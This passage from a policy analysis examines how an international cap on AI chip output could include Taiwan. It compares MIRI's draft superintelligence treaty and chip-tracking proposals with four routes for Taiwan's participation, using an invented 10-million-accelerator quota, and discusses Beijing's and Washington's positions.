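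Legislators may first vote on internationally agreed chip controls when the Cabinet sends them the trade agreement with the United States, probably in 2027. It would also remove tariffs on American cars and farm goods, which are among some 6,300 products affected immediately, so legislators could vote against it for reasons that have little to do with chips.

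## How a limit on AI chips could include Taiwan

A new statute could give Taiwan's ministries the power to cap TSMC's output of AI chips, but someone would still have to set the level of the cap. Researchers have published several designs for international limits on AI chips or on the computing done with them. The most detailed one directly addresses Taiwan's position, though its text would need changes before Taiwan could use it.

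### The published drafts

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in California, wants governments to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at every mental task. Four of its researchers have drafted a treaty to do this, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The treaty would create a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban the largest training runs, gather AI chips into monitored data centres and track every new chip from the factory onwards. The researchers concede that governments do not yet have the political will for this.

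Article VI of the draft comes closest to a chip cap. It allows the coalition's Executive Council to limit the world's annual production of AI chips, leaving enough to replace old ones and permit "modest expansion" for approved uses. The draft does not set the limit or include a method for dividing it between countries. At first only the United States and China would sit on the Council. They would have to agree on every new measure, and either could veto a decision by the technical body that coordinates inspections. They could also amend the treaty by themselves, and their changes would bind every other member.

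Scher and colleagues write that Taiwan "complicates" their plan because it makes most of the world's AI chips. They suggest a three-sided arrangement like the one under which the IAEA inspects Taiwan's nuclear sites. Taiwan could also declare that it considers itself bound by the proposed treaty's principles and open its plants to inspectors. They say Taiwan follows the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty "without having signed it". This is wrong, because Taipei ratified that treaty before it lost its UN seat.

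The treaty text also conflicts with the suggestion that Taiwan could follow the rules without joining. Under Article I, only parties may own chip factories that could contribute to superintelligence if nobody supervised them. Article VI requires parties to refuse by default to sell AI chips or chipmaking machines to anyone outside the treaty. Read literally, these articles would give a non-member Taiwan no right to own TSMC's most advanced plants and no assurance of getting machines for them. No article sets out how a government joins, and the preamble refers only to "States". The drafters could solve much of this with a clause like the one in the Pacific tuna convention, which treats Taiwan as a member for nearly all purposes.

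The inspection rules have a similar gap. When the Council orders a challenge inspection (a short-notice visit to a suspected site), "the nation in which the site is present" must grant access within 24 hours. If the site were in Taiwan, Beijing would presumably claim to be that nation. The party under inspection must also approve the inspectors, so Taipei would have no say over them unless it counted as a party under the treaty.

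Taipei would find some of the terms hard to accept even as a full member. A government that withdrew would have to hand over its advanced chipmaking equipment or make it permanently inoperable during a 12-month notice period. For Taiwan, withdrawing would mean losing the main plants of TSMC, its largest company. The draft also restricts research into better ways of making AI chips, which is a large part of TSMC's business.

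Article XII is more dangerous for Taiwan. It allows parties to stop a superintelligence project by sabotage or, as a last resort, by military force, whether or not the target has joined. It forbids annexation, permanent occupation and the use of AI as a pretext for taking territory. Even so, China could claim to have evidence of a secret project and cite the article to justify a strike on Taiwan. The Council reviews such actions, but its decisions require consensus, so it could condemn the strike only if China agreed. The notes on this article do not mention Taiwan.

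If Taiwan stayed outside the agreement, friendly countries that had signed it would have limited freedom to help. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) says signatories would not have to enforce the ban on non-signatories themselves, but would have to "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" to enforce it. As a signatory, Japan, for example, could decline to sanction Taiwan but could not obstruct another government's reasonable sanctions.

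*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) contains a similar plan for tracking chips. Inspectors would follow each new AI chip through fabrication, testing and packaging until it was installed in a controlled building, and production would stop at any factory they could not track. Governments would by default refuse transfers of chips or chipmaking equipment to anyone outside the system. The plan relies on TSMC's dominance of advanced packaging, so inspectors would lose their most useful checkpoint if Taiwan stayed out.

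The central obligation in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) is for "State Parties" not to develop AI systems using more than a set amount of computing power. A chip factory could increase its output without breaking that rule, so a limit on training would depend much less on Taiwan's consent than a limit on production would. Governments might still want Taiwan's sales records to find out who had enough chips to cheat.

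### What factory inspectors would need to see

Few enough plants make AI chips that inspectors could cover them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that fewer than 20 factories are needed for AI chips. Scher and colleagues think only two or three plants can run the TSMC process used for most AI chips. Their draft calls for monitoring the makers of high-bandwidth memory as well as the plants that make, test, package and assemble the processors. It leaves the monitoring methods to an annex that has not been written.

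The paper cites the American–Soviet treaty of 1987 on intermediate-range missiles as a precedent. For thirteen years, inspectors could watch the gates of certain former missile factories, weigh large vehicles as they left and X-ray some of them. Chip inspectors would also need some access to the packaging lines, because a lorry can carry thousands of accelerators and nobody can tell what a chip does by looking at its box. On the packaging lines, inspectors could easily distinguish an accelerator from a phone chip by the large amount of memory attached to it. TSMC would probably prefer to have inspectors at its gates rather than beside its machines.

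### An invented cap of 10 million accelerators

An example with invented numbers helps to compare the ways Taiwan could take part. Without a limit, the world would make 15 million accelerators next year, 13.5 million of them in Taiwan. Governments agree on a cap of 10 million and reduce everyone's output in proportion. Taiwan may then make up to 9 million, China 500,000 and all other countries together 500,000.

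The negotiators would first have to define what counts as one accelerator. Scher and colleagues measure computing capacity in "H100-equivalents", based on the speed of Nvidia's H100 chip. If the cap used this unit, Taiwan's quota of 9 million would allow only 4.5 million chips that were twice as fast as an H100. Counting whole chips would be simpler, but it would give companies a reason to make each one as powerful as possible. The example counts whole chips to keep the arithmetic simple.

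| Route | Who sets Taiwan's quota | Who inspects | Who punishes a breach | Taiwan's vote | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Membership under a special name | All members, including Taiwan | An international body | The members, through smaller quotas or trade restrictions | Yes | Beijing refuses to sit with Taiwan, or Taiwan blocks a deeper cut |
| Three-sided inspection agreement | The governments behind the cap, with Taipei's initial consent | An international agency, with American inspectors in reserve | The agency's governing board, then Washington | None on the cap, but Taipei must agree to changes in its own agreement | The cap changes and Taiwan's quota does not, or the quota changes without Taipei's consent |
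| Deal between AIT and TECRO | Washington and Taipei | American officials | Washington | None on the cap, but Taipei can refuse to sign | China does not trust the American count |
| Domestic statute | Taiwan's legislature | Taiwanese officials | Taiwanese ministries and courts | None | Foreigners cannot check the output and owe Taiwan nothing |

### Membership under a special name

Taiwan could join a chip commission as Chinese Taipei, or in a new category such as "chip-producing entity", modelled on the "fishing entity" category. It would sign a separate instrument, accept the same duties as other members and take part in decisions. In the example, it would bargain over its 9 million like any other producer.

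That bargaining would start early, because China has a growing chip industry and would be unlikely to accept a quota of 500,000 for long. If China asked for 2 million, the other countries kept their 500,000 and the total did not change, Taiwan's quota would fall to 7.5 million. Under a consensus rule, Taipei could refuse, or agree in exchange for concessions such as a slower transfer or money for TSMC. Without a vote, it would depend on another government to ask for those concessions.

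The members could also handle a small breach without a crisis. If Taiwan produced 9.3 million accelerators against a quota of 9 million, they could deduct the extra 300,000 from its next quota, leaving 8.7 million. Taiwan accepted a similar deduction from its southern bluefin tuna quota.

Taiwan would gain the most from this route, but it would also be the hardest for Beijing to accept. Chinese officials sit with Taiwan's in the Pacific tuna commission, where Taiwan has one of several large fleets. In a chip commission, Taiwan would be by far the most important producer, and Chinese negotiators would have to ask it openly for concessions.

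### A three-sided inspection agreement

On this route Taiwan stays outside the treaty and signs an agreement with the United States and an international inspection agency. The treaty's members set the world total for AI chip output, and the agreement records how much of it Taiwan may produce. Inspectors count accelerators on Taiwan's packaging lines and report to the agency. If the agency has to leave, American inspectors take over, as they would under the 2013 nuclear agreement.

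The hardest clause to write would be the one on changing the limit. In the second year, the members might lower the world total from 10 million accelerators to 8 million, which would reduce Taiwan's proportional share to 7.2 million. If the agreement fixed Taiwan's quota at 9 million and Taipei refused to reopen it, world output would still be 9.8 million after everyone else had cut theirs. If the quota followed the world total automatically, output would stay within the limit, but Taiwan would lose 1.8 million accelerators because of a decision it had no vote in.

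As a compromise, the agreement could let the quota change automatically by up to 10 percent a year and require Taipei's consent for anything larger. In the second year, Taiwan's quota would then fall to 8.1 million, and the members would have to negotiate with Taipei over the remaining 900,000 of the cut. This would give Taipei some of the power of a vote without making it a member.

Any punishment of Taiwan would depend on who governed the agency. Under MIRI's draft, the Council could act against Taiwan only if the United States and China agreed. China therefore could not penalise Taiwan alone, and the United States could block a penalty even after a real breach. China would probably accept that risk only if it could see the inspectors' raw counts. The draft would allow this, because it requires the technical body to pass everything it learns to both governments.

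### A deal between AIT and TECRO

AIT and TECRO could probably reach an agreement faster than any larger group. Washington would promise other governments that Taiwan would stay within 9 million, and the two offices would sign an agreement saying so.

Officials have recently used a similar method for export controls. In June 2026 Taiwan agreed in principle to follow the American approach and limit AI chip sales to China based on processing power, according to bne IntelliNews' *Taiwan curbs advanced AI chip trade with China*. The two sides left the technical details to their senior officials. A chip cap could likewise have a short main agreement and a technical annex that officials update each year. American rules already bar TSMC from making advanced AI chips for Chinese customers, as TrendForce noted in June.

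The United States would be both the guarantor of the limit and the main customer for the chips. If American AI companies ran short of chips, Washington and Taipei could raise the quota from 9 million to 10.5 million by exchanging letters. World output would reach 11.5 million, and other governments might not find out for months. Beijing would therefore have little reason to limit its own factories based on an American count. It would want either its own inspectors in Taiwan, which Taipei would almost certainly refuse, or neutral ones, which would turn the deal into a three-sided agreement.

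### A domestic statute

Taiwan could also limit its own chip output. Its legislature would write the 9 million limit into law, the economics ministry would divide it among plants, and Taiwanese courts would punish companies that exceeded their share. No other government would have to recognise Taiwan or sign an agreement with it, and Beijing could not prevent the law from taking effect.

The penalties would have to be very large. If companies exceeded the quota by 10 percent, they would make an extra 900,000 accelerators, which would sell for about US$27 billion at US$30,000 each. A fixed fine like the one in the export control bill would not deter them.

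A statute would give other countries little assurance, because they would have to rely on the ministry's figures and a new majority in the legislature could repeal the law after an election. Taiwan would also get little in return. If it cut its output by 4.5 million accelerators without any promises from the other producers, they could increase their own output to replace it. Taiwan followed the ozone rules on similar terms, but the rest of the world was phasing out the same chemicals at the time.

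The statute is necessary for the other three routes, since only Taiwan's officials can license TSMC or fine it. Of those three, the inspection agreement looks the most achievable. Beijing has tolerated a version of it for more than fifty years, and it would provide chip counts that China and the United States could both use. Membership under a special name would probably last longer, because Taiwan would have helped make the rules. An AIT–TECRO deal would work best as a backup in case the international inspectors had to leave.

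### How Beijing might respond

China could object to Taiwan's participation by refusing to join any agreement that listed Taiwan as a party, or by announcing that its own signature covered the whole of China, including TSMC's plants. In the example, that claim would let Beijing describe 9.5 million of the 10 million accelerators as China's quota and demand a say in how Taiwan used its part. Neither Taipei nor Washington would accept this.

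Negotiators might avoid the question of Taiwan's status by giving quotas to factories instead of governments. An annex could name each plant and its annual limit. Chinese officials could then tell their public that the plants stood on Chinese soil, while Taiwanese officials could say that only they had agreed to the limits. The text would still have to identify who admits the inspectors. A phrase such as "the authorities that license the plant" would refer to Taipei without naming it, and Beijing could tolerate that without endorsing it.

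China would have reason to tolerate a limit on Taiwan's AI chip output in some form. TSMC cannot make advanced AI chips for Chinese customers, so nearly all of the 4.5 million accelerators Taiwan gave up would have gone to non-Chinese buyers, mainly American companies. China would also need reliable counts from Taiwan, because hidden production there would mostly benefit the United States. Beijing would therefore probably accept inspectors in Taiwan more easily than it would accept giving Taiwan a vote.

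So far China and the United States have discussed much less ambitious measures. At the end of Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, they agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using President Trump's preferred term for AI, while China's State Council called it the "AI Dialogue". Neither government's description mentions chip production or Taiwan.

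The experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected the two countries to set up a system for notifying each other about AI incidents, but not to reach a comprehensive agreement on governing AI. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then need to agree on how serious an incident must be before one warned the other. Chris McGuire, a former American security official, thought the summit's modest results might already be close to the most the relationship allows.

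The dialogue had begun by November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two governments expected to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". They were still setting up the incident channel, according to Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

This resembles the beginning of the path MIRI's researchers describe. Its six stages start with joint declarations and secure communication between the United States and China. Negotiations over chip production come only in the third stage, and the formal treaty in the fourth. Other countries would join a system that the two had already tested on each other.

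Taipei would have reason to object to that order, because Washington and Beijing might have settled the unit, the total and the inspection methods before anyone consulted it. Taiwanese legislators could then refuse to pass the necessary statute, even if they supported a cap in principle. The two governments could reduce this risk by consulting Taipei before the third stage. Washington could do so privately through the American Institute in Taiwan (AIT), so Beijing would not have to meet Taiwanese officials.

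### Washington's leverage in 2026

The United States has the most influence over whether Taiwan accepts a cap, and the trade agreement the two signed in January 2026 shows how it uses that influence. Taiwanese companies committed to investing US$250 billion in American semiconductor and AI industries. Taiwan's government agreed to provide another US$250 billion in credit to support them, according to the Stimson Center. In return, Washington agreed to lower its tariffs on Taiwanese goods.

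The deal has not ended US pressure on companies to make chips in the United States. In September, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said those that do not would face tariffs, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan flexes chip diplomacy muscles* (2026). By then, TSMC's planned investment in Arizona had grown to US$265 billion, from US$165 billion a year earlier. Young Liu, chairman of the electronics maker Foxconn, said companies now had to "make with Taiwan, not in Taiwan". Tien Wu of ASE, the largest chip-packaging company, agreed, saying, "I don't think we have a choice." The Agreement on Reciprocal Trade still awaits a vote in Taiwan's legislature.

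Taiwan would therefore find it hard to refuse a cap that Washington seriously wanted. But the same pressure could distort the cap. American officials might insist that 2 million of Taiwan's 9 million accelerators be made in Arizona instead. Taiwan's quota would fall to 7 million, but world output would stay at 10 million, so the transfer would make nobody safer. Taipei would reasonably suspect that Washington was using a safety agreement to complete the shift of chip production to the United States that it had begun with tariffs.

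The move to Arizona also gives Taiwan a reason to negotiate early. If Taiwan's share of production fell to half, other governments could limit chip output much more effectively without it and would have less reason to offer it a vote or compensation. A quota based on past output would also be larger for Taiwan if negotiators chose a baseline year before the new American plants reached full production.

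### Taiwan's place in Pax Silica

Pax Silica is a US-led group of partners formed to secure the supply of chips, AI infrastructure and the materials they require. In January 2026, nine partners had signed its declaration and five other participants, including Taiwan, had not, according to TAG24's *US declares Taiwan a "vital partner" as tensions simmer with China*. The Philippines became the thirteenth signatory in April.

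Taiwan attended the group's summit in Washington in June, again as a non-signatory, CNA reported. The State Department told CNA that Taiwan's advanced manufacturing played a key role in the AI revolution. A senior American diplomat said at the summit that advanced chips and AI infrastructure must stay in the hands of trusted partners, according to Focus Taiwan's *U.S. urges trusted partners to safeguard AI technologies at summit* (2026).

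Taiwan seems to have kept this status since then. In September James Huang, the head of Taiwan's trade promotion body, called Pax Silica a "very, very important alliance" and said Taiwan and the Philippines could support each other through it. *Pax Silica could boost Taiwan-Philippines tech ties, Taiwan trade chief says* (2026) reports his comments and mentions no plan for Taiwan to sign.

Like the network of AI safety institutes, Pax Silica does not include China, so China's presence cannot explain why Taiwan is not a full member. The signatories' one-China policies probably explain this, though Taipei may have had its own reasons. Either way, Taiwan could end up taking part in a chip agreement without signing it, even if the agreement left China out.

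Pax Silica would be an awkward place to negotiate a cap, because its purpose is to make AI hardware easier to supply. But its members already discuss who should have access to advanced chips, and Taiwan takes part in those discussions. They could start with a smaller step, such as a common method for counting accelerators as they leave the packaging line. This would help members enforce their export controls now, and inspectors could use the same counts later if governments agreed on a limit.

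### Whether Taiwan should have a vote

Taiwan's government has a strong claim to a vote on how the cut is made, because most of the lost output would be Taiwan's. In the example, the world gives up 5 million accelerators a year, and 4.5 million of those would have come from Taiwan. Any country that wanted more than its share would also have to take most of the extra from Taiwan's quota. Taiwan's officials also know better than anyone how a factory might hide its output.

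A vote would also make it easier for Taiwan to comply. No party has a majority in its legislature, which would have to pass the statute. A minister who had helped write the rules could tell legislators what Taiwan had demanded and received. If the minister could only report what Washington and Beijing had decided, the opposition could easily argue against the statute, and TSMC would have a better chance of persuading legislators to weaken it.

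Based on the numbers, including Taiwan seems justified even if China objects. A cap on every producer except China would limit 9.5 million of the 10 million accelerators, while a cap on every producer except Taiwan would limit only 1 million.

However, this comparison understates China's importance. Chinese companies develop some of the world's most capable models, and the United States would be unlikely to slow its own AI industry while China's remained free to grow. If Beijing refused to join unless Taiwan had no vote, Taiwan's supporters could lose the whole agreement by insisting on one. A vote might also gain Taiwan very little, since it has accepted nuclear inspections for decades without a seat in the IAEA.

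Giving Taiwan a vote could also delay a cut to the cap in an emergency. Scher and colleagues keep the number of decision-makers small so that the coalition can respond quickly, and they let the head of the technical body tighten some limits on training for 30 days before the Council votes. After a serious AI accident, governments might want to cut world chip output immediately from 10 million to 2 million. Taiwan's quota would fall from 9 million to 1.8 million, and its minister would face enormous pressure at home to delay the decision, which under a consensus rule would be enough to block the cut.

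The argument about emergencies is persuasive, but it only justifies denying Taiwan a veto over the world total. It hardly justifies denying Taiwan a vote on how to divide the total, define an accelerator or protect trade secrets during inspections, since none of these has to be settled within days of an accident. The nuclear precedent is also weaker than it looks, because Taiwan has more to lose by complying with a chip limit than in the nuclear case, and its partners have more to lose by punishing it. Its willing cooperation is therefore worth more.

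Negotiators could therefore give Taiwan a full vote on the division of quotas and on inspections, but let a large majority change the world total without Taiwan's consent. Taiwan would then need allies to block a cut, as it does in the Pacific tuna commission when members fail to reach consensus. If Beijing rejected even this, Taipei could still ask to be heard. MIRI's draft allows the Executive Council to invite other parties to the treaty to join its debates and see sensitive information without voting. The drafters would only have to let the council also invite a government that follows the rules without being a party.
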